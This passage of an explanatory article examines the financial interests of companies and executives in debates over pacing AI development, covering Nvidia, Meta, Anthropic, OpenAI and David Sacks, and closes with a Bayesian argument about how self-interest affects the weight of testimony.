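Nvidia makes its money from chips, and developers buy enormous numbers of them to train new models. It might lose less from pacing than one would expect, because under a scheme like Dean and Larsen's, developers would switch many chips from research to serving customers instead of turning them off. But companies order chips years ahead partly because they expect better models, so Huang has good reason to dislike talk of a slowdown.

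Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg wants to stop anyone from getting in the way of Meta's attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown would get in the way if every company could improve only at a fixed rate, because the leaders would stay ahead. But if all of them had to stop at the same level of capability, Meta could use the time to reach it.

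Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm. He and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. But while he was advising the White House, Craft led or joined a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for government contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned his White House job, according to Gizmodo.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market and reportedly planned to tell investors that it could pursue a market worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf says Amodei's worries about AI are evidently not strong enough to make him delay the listing.

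A general slowdown could help Anthropic. If everyone slowed equally, a company near the front would stay there and could spend less on racing to the next model. Safety rules also tend to cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. And a reputation for caution is valuable when selling to banks and hospitals.

But Anthropic also needs to grow. In its November securities filing, it disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Slowing its own products would therefore be a serious risk, and an even greater one if its competitors didn't slow down too. This may be why Amodei is so keen for a law to bind everyone.

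OpenAI has delayed its listing, but it too depends on investors, and early in the year it was trying to raise $100 billion. Investors don't necessarily reward frightening predictions. By June, Sam Altman and Amodei had both withdrawn earlier warnings that AI would destroy huge numbers of jobs, according to Fortune (2026), while their companies were considering listings. If such warnings were simply good advertising, both men would have had reason to keep making them.

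Sacks thinks the advertising is aimed at regulators. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", an attempt to get rules written for its own benefit, and he repeated the phrase "regulatory capture" about Amodei's November proposals. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* pointed out that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't have made an enemy of the federal government. The laws passed so far also don't fit the charge well. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers only large developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares most start-ups. A licensing system would keep out small rivals more effectively, and Sacks's suspicion would be more reasonable if Amodei's testing rules also applied to small rivals.

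Some of Anthropic's critics are AI safety advocates. In a debate described by Semafor, the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried, but complained that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster.

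The statement damages Anthropic's reputation, but it doesn't help the case against pacing. If even the developer that talks most about safety can't be trusted to be safe, that is a reason for someone else to set limits.

### What an interest can prove

Suppose you have no idea whether AI needs to slow down, so you put the chance that it doesn't at 50%. An independent expert then tells you it doesn't. She would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her statement is therefore four times as likely if it is true, and you should now be 80% sure that AI doesn't need to slow down.

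Now suppose a chief executive tells you the same thing. He would say it 90% of the time if it were true and, because his share price depends on it, 80% of the time if it were false. His statement should raise your confidence only from 50% to about 53%. A financial interest makes a person's word less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite true. Otherwise Huang's interest in selling chips would prove that AI should slow down, and Amodei's share listing would prove that it shouldn't.

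People's statements are more informative when they go against their own interests. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he left the company and warned about it. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter asking for tools to pace AI, although Meta opposes industry-wide coordination. Cannon-Brookes's promise to buy shares also commits his own money, but it shows his confidence in Atlassian, which is not evidence that he is right about the safety of AI.

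An interest also matters much less when a speaker gives reasons that other people can check. Anyone can read the Sherman Act, whatever Sacks has invested in, and test Amodei's claims against METR's reports. Cannon-Brookes thinks Atlassian can't stop the race because countries are competing, and people can check that too. But the published reports give no reason for his view that AI probably doesn't need a pause except AI's benefits, so readers have only his word on the risks.
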